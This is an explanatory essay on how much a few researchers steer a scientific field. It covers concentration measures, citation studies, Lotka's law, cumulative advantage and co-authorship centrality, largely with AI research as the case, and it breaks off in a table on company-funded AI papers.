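# How far a handful of researchers steer the research agenda of a whole field

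## What it means to steer a research field

A researcher steers a field by changing what other researchers work on, or how they work, compared with what they would have done otherwise. Steering differs from concentration, which is the degree to which a field's papers, citations or key ideas come from a few of its members. In most sciences a small share of researchers write a large share of the papers and collect an even larger share of the citations, prizes and grants, but a field can be highly concentrated without anyone in it steering very much.

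In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition flows to those who already have it, a process called cumulative advantage. He also held that several people tend to make the same discovery independently, so science would reach it whoever was working at the time. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested this second claim on large-scale data in *Is Science Inevitable?* and agreed with Merton. Together, his two ideas imply that a few people receive the credit for work that others would soon have done.

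*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a healthy science as one in which nobody sets the agenda and thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity despite the pull of funders and fashion. It warns that large AI systems built for science, such as the US government's Genesis programme, lock in the agenda of the few institutions that build them, because research outside that agenda becomes slower and harder to fund.

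Much of the argument concerns deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on large amounts of data. Most leading systems share one design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that settle a sentence's meaning. Building such a system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A frontier laboratory is a company laboratory that trains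 the most capable models of its time; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one.

### Credit, contribution and steering

Steering is the difference a person makes to other people's work. It is distinct from contribution, which is the work the person did, and from credit, which is recognition such as citations, prizes, or a method named after them. The three often go together, which is why people confuse them, but one can occur without the others.

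Suppose that a researcher named Anna publishes a faster way to train speech-recognition systems in March. A group in another country has drafted a paper on the same method and would have published it in May. Over ten years, Anna's paper gathers 4,000 citations, and textbooks name the method after her. Her contribution is real, but if she had gone into law instead, the field would have had the method two months later and done much the same things with it. Ben, in the same field, spends three years recording speech in forty languages that no one else planned to record, and gives the recordings away. His paper gathers 160 citations, but dozens of groups use the recordings to build systems for languages they would otherwise have left alone. Ben has steered the field more than Anna has, although his paper has far fewer citations.

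Counterfactual impact is the name for the quantity on which they differ:

$$\text{counterfactual impact} = Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}}$$

Here Y is the outcome of interest, such as the number of groups working on a topic five years later, in the world with the person and in the world without them. Nobody observes the world without them, so every estimate of steering needs a substitute for it. The impact can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages their spine. The paramedics would have saved the person without damaging the spine. A famous project can likewise harm a field if it keeps someone from starting a better one. According to the guide, replacement is most likely in crowded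 areas, and Anna's area was crowded.

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, are in Anna's position often enough for economists to measure it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database to which scientists must submit each structure before publication, and which keeps it hidden for some months. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before the winner's version became public. The losers had finished, so the field would soon have had the result without the winner. The losing paper still received 21% fewer citations. Reputation also affected credit, even though the contributions were nearly identical. A well-regarded laboratory that beat a little-known one took 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-regarded one took only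 46%. These races involved about 5% of projects, in a field where each question has one right answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often scientists are replaceable in general.

Many citations record hardly any influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how far particular references had shaped the research choices in their papers, on a scale from "very minor" to "very major". About 54% of the references had at most a minor influence. A reference with a single citation had an estimated 6.2% chance of having had a major influence on the author who cited it, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Famous papers therefore change other people's work more than their citation counts suggest, which is evidence that a few researchers do steer a field. However, only about 15% of those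 invited finished the survey, and it measured the influence of papers, not whether the same research would have happened without them. An author whose project grew out of one group's method would truthfully report a major influence, but would have said the same of a rival group's paper if the first group had never published.

Credit can also lead to steering later. In the same survey, a random 15% of the forms showed how often the reference had been cited. Seeing the count lowered authors' opinion of papers in the less-cited half and had little effect on their opinion of the rest. Authors also tended to discover highly cited papers earlier in a project, when their plans could still change, and to read them more closely. Only the effect on perceived quality comes from the experiment, and the other findings are correlations. Still, Anna, who was replaceable in March, could plausibly become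 hard to replace in this way ten years later, because people by then read whatever she writes.

### How one person can steer others

A researcher can change the work of others through at least six channels:

- Choosing problems. A respected researcher who takes up a question and makes progress on it draws others to it.
- Building tools and datasets. Shared software and data make some projects cheap, and so make them common.
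- Training students. Former students carry a supervisor's questions and methods into laboratories of their own.
- Gatekeeping. Editors, reviewers and hiring committees accept or refuse what other people bring to them.
- Directing money and computing power. Whoever sets a budget decides in advance which projects are possible.
- Public example. By what they publish, refuse to do or warn against, prominent researchers show their colleagues what is acceptable.

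Tools and datasets matter especially in machine learning because of benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes benchmarks as coordinating researchers around shared problems and measuring progress towards shared goals. Whoever creates a popular benchmark sets a target for researchers they will never meet. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that the laboratories and funders who set conference aims and review standards reinforce these targets by rewarding high scores on shared benchmarks over engagement with social and ethical questions. This is a critic's interpretation, not a measurement, but the mechanism it describes doesn't require anyone to give explicit orders.

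Funding steers scientists less easily than it might seem. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated from US National Institutes of Health data that getting scientists to make even a small move to a neighbouring topic takes substantial funding. Computing power may have a stronger influence in deep learning, since a group without it cannot do certain experiments. Such groups can study smaller models and efficient methods, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Access to computing power can also steer research within a company. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) said that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems, anything close to the 20% of computing power it had promised, and that senior managers routinely refused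 the team's requests for more.

Much of the power in a case like this comes with the post, whoever holds it, and this difficulty recurs throughout the subject. If any likely head of research at OpenAI would have turned down the same requests, the managers who did so made little difference as individuals, however much the refusals hurt the team. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a growing concern that a small number of companies shape what AI research examines and leaves unexamined. Even if that concern is right, it remains unclear how much any one person inside those companies matters.

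### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912 and which economists apply mostly to incomes. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. To compute it, put the n people in order from least to most, call the amount held by the person at rank i *y*ᵢ, and apply

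$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,y_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

If five authors have 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 citations, the total is 100. Multiplying each count by its rank, from lowest to highest, and adding the results gives 1 + 2 + 6 + 24 + 450 = 483. The Gini coefficient is then G = (2 × 483)/(5 × 100) − 6/5 = 1.932 − 1.2, or about 0.73. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) derives a maximum of (n − 1)/n for n people, which is 0.8 for five, so 0.73 is closer to the extreme than it looks.

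A top share is a simpler measure, the fraction of the total that the highest-ranked people hold. In the example, the top fifth, which is one author, has 90% of the citations, and the top two have 96%. Both numbers are useful because very different fields can have the same Gini coefficient, as *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) warns in its study of citations to preprints and journals. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) works through the example of five authors with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 citations, who have a Gini coefficient of 0.4. Five authors with 0, 0, 7, 7 and 7 citations have the same coefficient, but three of them hold a third of the citations each, while one author in the first group holds half.

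The answer also depends on who counts as a member of the field. Adding five authors with no citations to the original five raises the coefficient from 0.73 to 0.87, although nobody's citations have changed. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.59 across 703 institutions when it counts every author, and 0.39 across 369 institutions when it counts only first authors, who usually did most of the work. It concludes that leadership is more widely spread than participation. But the smaller sample leaves out the 334 institutions that never supplied a first author. Counting each of them as zero raises the first-author figure to 0.68, which would suggest that leadership is less widely spread than participation.

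The choice of what to count can also be debatable. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) gave each benchmark for language models a score that combined its citations with the number of programmers who had bookmarked its code, then divided the score among its authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions was 0.89. Over the same period, model development spread to more organisations, with 95 releasing their first model in 2023 alone. This contrast fits the idea that a few groups write the tests that many others try to pass. However, the score measures attention, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone chose a different project because of a benchmark.

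### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of papers and citations can show how concentrated a field is and whether it is becoming more so, but not whether the field could have done without a particular researcher. A researcher the field needed and one it didn't could both have 4,000 citations.

Network studies map who writes with whom, or which institutions produced which work, and measure each member's centrality, or how well connected they are. One common measure, betweenness, is how often a member lies on the shortest path between two others. In the benchmark network that Cebrian and colleagues built, the top 15% of members accounted for more than 80% of the paths with high betweenness. A person in such a position could pass ideas between groups that otherwise have little contact, but the map does not show whether any idea travelled that way, or whether it would have spread by another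 route. Cebrian and colleagues also used a language model to identify each author's institution and did not reconcile variant names, so one university under two spellings could appear as two.

Histories show who persuaded whom, when, and against what resistance, which the maps do not. But they lack a comparison showing how the field would have developed without those people. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", imagined alternatives that writers choose because they support a conclusion already reached. *Astrometry history* (2018), an account of how scientists rescued Hipparcos, a satellite project to measure the positions of stars, quotes a correspondent's reply to the suggestion that the project needed each of seven named people. The correspondent agreed that the rescue was remarkable but questioned the need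 to add "a proof of the unprovable".

Independent discovery is the most direct evidence that a person was replaceable, because someone else did make the same discovery. The published record probably understates how often this happens, since teams that lose a race often abandon their projects without publishing. Hill and Stein chose the protein database partly to avoid this problem. Independent discoveries can also differ in ways that matter. The correspondent on Hipparcos thought that without Einstein physics would very probably have reached some functional equivalent of relativity, but with a different interpretation. If the interpretation shaped what physicists did next, Einstein steered them even though someone else would have found the equations.

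In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes one group's situation but not a similar group's, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of what would have happened without the event. Hill and Stein's races come close to this, since the order of finishing was hard to predict, but they are used to estimate the reward for being first. For studying steering, the most useful events are the unexpected deaths of star scientists, those in the top few percent of a field by citations, funding or honours, because they remove the person and leave the rest of the field in place. Such studies give averages over many people, mostly in fields with good records, so they reveal little about any one scientist. They also miss earlier influence, because a scientist who dies at sixty may have set the field's direction at thirty-five, long before the years being compared.

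## How unevenly papers and citations are spread

Paper counts are the oldest evidence on concentration in science. They follow a pattern regular enough to write as a formula, but the pattern is harder to explain because several different processes produce much the same inequality.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors who write n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than N papers, the share of authors with exactly n papers is

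$$p(n) = \frac{1/n^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1/k^2}$$

If N is 100, the sum in the denominator is about 1.635, so 1/1.635, or 61%, of authors write a single paper. About 6% write ten or more. The number of authors who write n papers is proportional to 1/n², so the number of papers they write together is proportional to n × 1/n², or 1/n. The sum of 1/n is 5.19 for n from 1 to 100 and 2.36 for n from 10 to 100, so the 6% write about 45% of all papers.

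The choice of cut-off hardly changes the share of authors with one paper, but it greatly changes the share of papers by prolific authors.

| Most papers anyone writes | Authors with one paper | Authors with ten or more | Papers by authors with ten or more | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62% | 4.5% | 29% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 61% | 5.8% | 45% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 6.3% | 62% | 0.71 |

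Under the formula, authors with 100 to 1,000 papers write about as many papers in total as authors with 10 to 100, so each tenfold rise in the maximum number of papers per author adds about the same amount to the total. With no maximum, the average number of papers per author is infinite. An estimate of how much the most prolific people write therefore depends heavily on a handful of authors at the top, where there is the least data.

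Lotka left the most prolific researchers out of his own fit. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reconstructed his data, which covered 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B and 1,325 physicists from a table of outstanding contributions. His best-fitting exponents, the powers to which n is raised, were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He excluded chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17 because the numbers above those limits fluctuated too much. The people he excluded had written 17% of the chemists' papers and 13% of the physicists'. One of them, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers. Lotka suspected that such totals were not one person's work, since he had credited each joint paper to its senior author alone. He also found his exponents by fitting a straight line to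 a graph with logarithmic scales, a method statisticians now consider unreliable.

Later work suggests that the inverse square is only a rough guide. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that a lognormal distribution fitted researchers' total publications best among several curves. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of people's totals form a bell curve, and extremely prolific authors are rarer than under Lotka's formula. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) fitted an exponent of 2.84 to AI papers published from 2008 to 2017, which implies that 81% of authors wrote one paper and fewer than 1% wrote ten or more.

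### Cumulative advantage

In 1968, Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to explain why recognition piles up. Readers tended to credit laureates for papers they had written with unknown colleagues, and when two people made the same discovery, the better-known one tended to get the credit. Recognition then brings grants, good students and free time, which make the next success easier. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have being given more. The advantage of well-regarded laboratories in the protein races Hill and Stein studied is a modern example.

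In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a mathematical model. In the form that textbooks usually give, papers appear one at a time and each cites m earlier papers. A citation goes to paper i, which already has kᵢ citations, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{k_i + 1}{\sum_j (k_j + 1)}$$

If each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to its citation count plus 1, a new paper with no citations still has a chance. For four papers with 9, 4, 1 and 0 citations, adding 1 to each gives 10, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 18. The first paper then has a 10/18, or 56%, chance of getting the next citation, and the last has a 6% chance. If the first paper gets it, its chance of getting the one after that rises to 11/19, or 58%.

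Under this rule, older papers collect far more citations. If each paper cites m others, a paper published when the field had s papers will have, on average, (t/s)^(m/(m+1)) − 1 citations by the time the field has t papers. With ten references per paper, in a field of 100,000 papers, the 1,000th paper will have about 65 citations and the 10,000th about 7, even though the model assumes no difference in quality between them. Price showed that this process produces long-tailed distributions like Lotka's. With ten references per paper, the number of papers with k citations falls roughly as 1/k^2.1 for large k.

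Unequal talent can produce a similar pattern. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that a scientist's output depends on several abilities multiplied together, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up. Someone who is 50% better at each of four such tasks would be about five times as productive (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and multiplying many factors gives a lognormal distribution. So we cannot tell from the shape of the distribution whether the people at the top are better or luckier.

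According to *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, inequality in publications rises clearly with career age in the exact sciences, engineering, biology and health, as cumulative advantage predicts. In the humanities, it shows no clear association with career age. Inequality could also rise over a career if more able researchers improve faster.

### The Ortega hypothesis

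In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science advances largely through the work of mediocre people. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this idea the Ortega hypothesis and tested it in a 1972 paper on citations in physics. They found that even minor papers disproportionately cited the work of a small, eminent group. They concluded that ordinary scientists contribute little to progress, and suggested that having fewer scientists might not slow science down.

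Later work with more data supported the first part of this. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) found that highly cited papers cite earlier highly cited papers more than little-cited papers do.

The main objection is that better-known scientists get cited more. If a famous physicist and an unknown one publish equally useful results, people are more likely to have read the famous one's paper and to cite it. Reference lists would then favor the elite even if ordinary scientists had done half of the useful work. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis*, added that reference lists leave out much of what a paper draws on. Well-known methods and routine measurements often go uncited. The opposite error also occurs, since the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that many references had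 little influence on the papers that cited them. Bornmann's study has the same weakness because it uses citations to measure both the importance of papers and the sources of that importance.

Another problem with the suggestion to have fewer scientists is that nobody knows in advance which ones to keep. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, point out that the approach now dominating AI spent decades as a minority programme that most of the field had discarded. Funding only the most cited researchers in the 1990s could easily have ended it.

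The Coles are still partly right, since the most cited papers in Teplitskiy's survey were also the most likely to have had a major influence. Most researchers seem to rely on the work of a few, but that doesn't mean the others are dispensable.

### Rising inequality in citations and topics

Citations have become more concentrated among the most cited scientists. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, linked 26 million papers to more than 4 million authors in 118 disciplines. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of citations going to the most cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% to 21%, and the Gini coefficient for citations across authors rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Part of the increase is due to collaboration, because the top 1% increased the number of papers they co-wrote much faster than other scientists did, and a paper's citations count for every co-author.

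Lu and colleagues examined 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and computed a Gini coefficient for each year to measure how unevenly papers were spread across these words. This coefficient stayed flat through the rise of the Web and the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when eight researchers published the transformer. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years.

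Growth in the literature alone probably doesn't explain the rise in the keyword figure. A larger literature contains more rare words, which could raise the figure even if researchers' interests stayed the same, but computer science also grew before 2017, when the coefficient was flat. The citation figure leaves out papers that received no citations in a given year, so it understates the inequality among all papers. It also differs from the findings of Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025). In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, they studied 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences and found yearly Gini coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8, with no steady rise. Most of the conferences were at their most equal around 2019 to 2021, and concentration then increased again.

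Lu and Ma's figures describe papers and topics, so they could rise without any researcher becoming more dominant. If ten authors each write ten papers, one with 91 citations and nine with a single citation each, the Gini coefficient is 0.81 across the 100 papers but 0 across the authors, because each author has 100 citations. Of the citation studies described here, only Nielsen and Andersen's shows that particular researchers are collecting a larger share of citations.

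Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring steering by following individual researchers between fields. They labelled each author each year by the area in which they published most (AI, systems or theory) and counted 918,862 switches between areas. About 54% ended in AI. Up to half would have ended there even if as many people had left AI as joined it, so the figure means that at least 70,000 more switches went into AI than out of it. The people most likely to switch were fairly well established, at the 82nd percentile for past output and about 32 years after their first paper, although Lu and colleagues call them mid-career. So AI attracted people who already had work of their own to continue. The counts don't show who or what persuaded them. A famous paper, better-paid jobs and plentiful funding could each have done so.

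Concentration could also affect who decides which papers are accepted. Several large AI conferences now require authors to review submissions, and the more an author submits, the more they may have to review. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers per round while the others submit about two. When everyone reviews equally, the five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing. Under the two stronger versions of the rule, they do about 31% and 34%. Reviewers in the simulation prefer papers close to their own interests, so accepted papers cluster more tightly around the interests of the prolific scientists. Lu and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand and present it as a proof that this can happen. Much of the result follows from the assumption about reviewers' preferences.

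Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) view such rules more favourably in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. They found that nearly all the growth in computer science papers comes from growth in the number of authors, who could also review. The effect of a rule also depends on its details. For its 2027 meeting, the ICLR conference on machine learning lets each author appear on at most one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. A prolific author could comply by having co-authors review, which would spread the power to accept and reject papers more widely than in the simulation.

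### Counting authors instead of papers

Author-level figures for AI are scarcer, and the ones that exist count different things. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix*, studied seven computing conferences from 2010 to 2024. The Gini coefficients across authors ran from 0.60 to 0.77, with 0.64 for KDD, a conference on data mining and the closest of the seven to mainstream AI research. These are inequalities in an adjusted publication rate:

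$$R = \frac{T}{4 + 2(n-1)}$$

T is an author's number of papers at the conference in a four-year period, and n is the number of years in which they published there. An author with one paper in the period scores 1/4, or 0.25, while an author with one paper every year scores 4/10, or 0.4, for four times as many papers. This discount narrows the gap between regular and occasional authors, but counting periods without a paper as zero widens it again. The result is therefore hard to compare with a Gini coefficient for raw counts.

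*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a median h-index of about 10 among authors at 13 AI conferences, with only a small number reaching 50. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. It rises with the length of a career, so some of the spread is the difference between students and professors.

How a study shares credit among co-authors makes an even bigger difference. Whole counting credits every author with one paper, fractional counting divides the paper equally among them, and first-author counting credits only the first author listed. The head of a laboratory who appears on 20 papers with ten authors each, and never first, has 20 papers by whole counting, 2 by fractional counting and none by first-author counting. A colleague who writes four papers alone has 4 by every method, and so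 is less prolific than the laboratory head by whole counting but more prolific by the other two.

Li and colleagues measured these differences on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The average computer science paper had 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. Over the same period, the average author's yearly output rose 53% by whole counting, from 1.54 papers to 2.36, but fell from 0.58 to 0.50 by fractional counting, because the credit for each paper was split among more people.

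Fractional output has also become more unequal. Its Gini coefficient rose by 11.3% between 2021 and 2025, the largest four-year rise since 2010, while the average hardly changed. Based on counts from Li and colleagues, about 2,500 authors had more than four fractional papers in 2025. They made up 0.8% of the 309,000 people who published and received about 11% of the credit. But some of the rise comes from the bottom of the distribution. Of the authors with less than a quarter of a paper in 2025, 90% had a single paper with at least five authors. If a laboratory starts listing its students as authors, measured inequality can rise even though the most prolific people are doing nothing different.

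Membership of the top group also changes quickly. Only 22% of the 2025 group had been above four fractional papers in 2021. Li and colleagues also grouped authors by their output in 2018–2020 and found that about nine-tenths of the later growth in the spread of output came from widening differences within groups. If past output were the main source of later advantage, differences between groups should have contributed more. Cumulative advantage may still play a role, since the historically most prolific authors made the largest average gains, and two people with equal output can have very different reputations. Li and colleagues suggest that unequal access to AI tools, or unequal skill in using them, might explain the divergence, but they didn't test this.

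Papers in mathematics became more unevenly spread among authors within a year. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared mathematics papers on arXiv from January to August 2025 with those from the same months of 2026. The Gini coefficient for papers per author rose from 0.272 to 0.313, and the share of the top 1% of authors rose from 5.4% to 6.5%. The number of authors with ten or more papers rose from 107 to 289. These coefficients are much lower than Lotka's law would suggest, largely because most people publish only one paper in eight months.

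arXiv received roughly twice as many mathematics papers in September 2026 as in September 2025. Contaldi (2026) found that about two-thirds of the increase came from a larger number of distinct authors, so a few people with AI tools do not account for most of it. Contaldi also warns that a larger sample will contain more people above any fixed paper count, and more people who share a name and can be mistaken for one prolific author, even if nobody's publishing habits have changed.

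### Concentration without status

Merton's explanation depends on readers knowing who is famous. Two studies from 2026 removed that knowledge and still found concentration. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collect data, build theories and copy parts of each other's theories. The simulated scientists had no reputations and could see only how well each theory seemed to fit the data. When they adjusted their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, inequality reached levels similar to those in real scientific communities, and the theories became worse at describing the simulated world. People can therefore create an elite just by copying what appears to work. The theories that everyone copied weren't reliably the best, because the scientists tested them only on the data they had happened to collect.

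Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, ran an experiment on language models, which researchers increasingly use to find and choose references. They took 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, each with 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, a model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten.

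The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 of that model's prompts. The models' preferences were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.65. In general, the models chose papers on core methods and theory over papers on applications.

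The preference followed the papers' content. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved titles and abstracts to different invented authors and positions, the citations moved with the text. When other models reworded the abstracts, the preferences stayed almost the same. Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were indistinguishable from random. The most cited tenth of the papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance on those tasks.

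This shows that concentration can arise without any visible sign of status, so a concentrated citation record doesn't prove that readers are following famous names. The result is weaker evidence about what drives human citations. The experts spread their choices evenly when they couldn't see names or counts, as one would expect if status causes much of the concentration among human readers. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and an even spread could also mean that the papers, all moderately successful, were about equally good. Status may also have reached the models indirectly, since they may have learned which kinds of work attract citations from existing literature, which reflects decades of human attention to prominent people. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether this happened or whether the models simply apply similar criteria for what makes a paper citable.

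When Alemohammad and colleagues divided the choices equally among all eleven models, 72% of the excess concentration remained. Researchers who rely on different companies' models would therefore still tend to be recommended the same papers, whoever wrote them.

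## Central researchers and the companies that employ them

Network studies map the connections between researchers, whereas counts of papers and citations treat each researcher separately. In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. In a citation network, each point is a paper, and an arrow runs from it to every earlier paper it cites. Co-authorship shows who had the chance to pass on ideas in person, and citations show which earlier work authors acknowledged.

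### Measuring centrality

Suppose that Carla, David and Emre have all written papers with one another. Emre has also written one with Fatima, and Fatima has written one with Grace. Three common measures describe how central each of them is:

- Degree centrality is the share of the other people with whom someone has written. Emre has three co-authors out of a possible four, so his score is 0.75.
- Closeness centrality is the number of other people divided by the total number of steps needed to reach them all. Emre is one step from Carla, David and Fatima and two from Grace, so his score is 4/5, or 0.8.
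- Betweenness centrality is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through someone. Emre connects Carla and David to both Fatima and Grace, which makes four pairs.

For person i in a network of N people, the formulas are

$$C_D(i) = \frac{\text{co-authors of } i}{N-1} \qquad C_C(i) = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{j \neq i} d(i,j)} \qquad C_B(i) = \sum_{s<t;\ s,t \neq i} \frac{g_{st}(i)}{g_{st}}$$

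Here d(i,j) is the number of steps between i and j, gₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and gₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. The last sum counts each pair of people once.

| Researcher | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| David | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Emre | 0.75 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Fatima | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Grace | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |

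Carla, David and Fatima have two co-authors each. Fatima's betweenness is 3, while Carla's and David's are 0, because only Fatima has worked with Grace. Emre scores highest on every measure, but that doesn't make him hard to replace. If Carla writes one paper with Fatima, his betweenness falls from 4 to 1, because the others then have a route that bypasses him. He may have been the only link just because nobody else had needed to form another.

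### Well-connected authors and citations

In machine learning, papers by well-connected researchers receive more citations. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 17,942 papers published between 2005 and 2024 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For each paper, they built a co-authorship network from earlier papers, so later citations could not affect the authors' positions. They compared how central its authors were in that network with the paper's citation percentile among papers from the same year.

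Of the standard centrality measures, closeness predicted citations best. Its correlation with the citation percentile was 0.38 when the network covered the previous eight years, compared with 0.28 for degree and 0.20 for betweenness. Researchers who bridge different groups, which is what betweenness measures, therefore had only a modest citation advantage. Long-standing connections mattered more than recent ones, as the correlation for closeness rose from 0.31 with a one-year network to 0.39 with a sixteen-year network.

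Jie and colleagues also designed a version of closeness that accounts for the age of each connection and the number of joint papers. The best-fitting version gave a connection about 22% more weight for each year of its age, although they had expected recent connections to count for more. Centrality may therefore partly measure how long someone has been publishing at these conferences. The new version did hardly better than ordinary closeness, with a correlation of 0.380 against 0.378.

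Well-connected authors might simply work on more popular topics. To allow for this, Jie and colleagues trained a language model to predict each paper's citation percentile from its title, abstract, conference and year. On papers the model had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real percentiles. They then included these predictions in a regression on papers from 2015 to 2020. Adding centrality raised the share of variation in citation percentiles that the regression explained from 60.45% to 60.83%, a statistically significant but tiny improvement.

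The estimated effect of centrality may also be too small. A correlation of 0.70 on unseen papers corresponds to about 48% of the variation, well below the regression's 60%. This gap suggests that the regression included papers the language model had trained on. Its predictions for those papers would already reflect their actual citations, including any that came from the authors' connections, and would leave less for centrality to explain.

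Jie and colleagues also estimated the effect of a co-author whose centrality is at least 50% higher than the first author's. For a paper that would otherwise rank in the middle, the gain is roughly two to four percentile points. The effect persisted after they controlled for the text, the number of authors and the first author's own centrality, but lost statistical significance when they let it vary with the authors' centrality. They suggest that honorary authorship, in which a prominent person signs a paper without contributing much, explains the gain. But they have no data on who did the work, and senior researchers who join only promising projects would produce the same pattern.

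Finally, they tested whether centrality helps predict citations. Adding it to four kinds of machine learning model cut the mean squared error by 2.4% to 4.8%. Even the largest cut reduced the typical error only from 19.2 to 18.8 percentile points.

Quality, visibility and influence could each explain these findings. Central authors may run better experiments, which a title and abstract would not reveal. Their papers may also be more visible because more people know the researchers. Visibility matters at least in structural biology, where Hill and Stein found that well-regarded laboratories received more citations for nearly identical results. Or central authors may change what other people work on. Jie and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, and controlling for the text may remove the kind of influence most relevant to steering. If a central researcher has made a topic popular,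 everyone's papers on it will attract citations, and the language model's predictions will include the researcher's effect as part of the topic's.

### Company-funded papers

Many prominent AI researchers work for companies, so some of their apparent personal influence may come from their employers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

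| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

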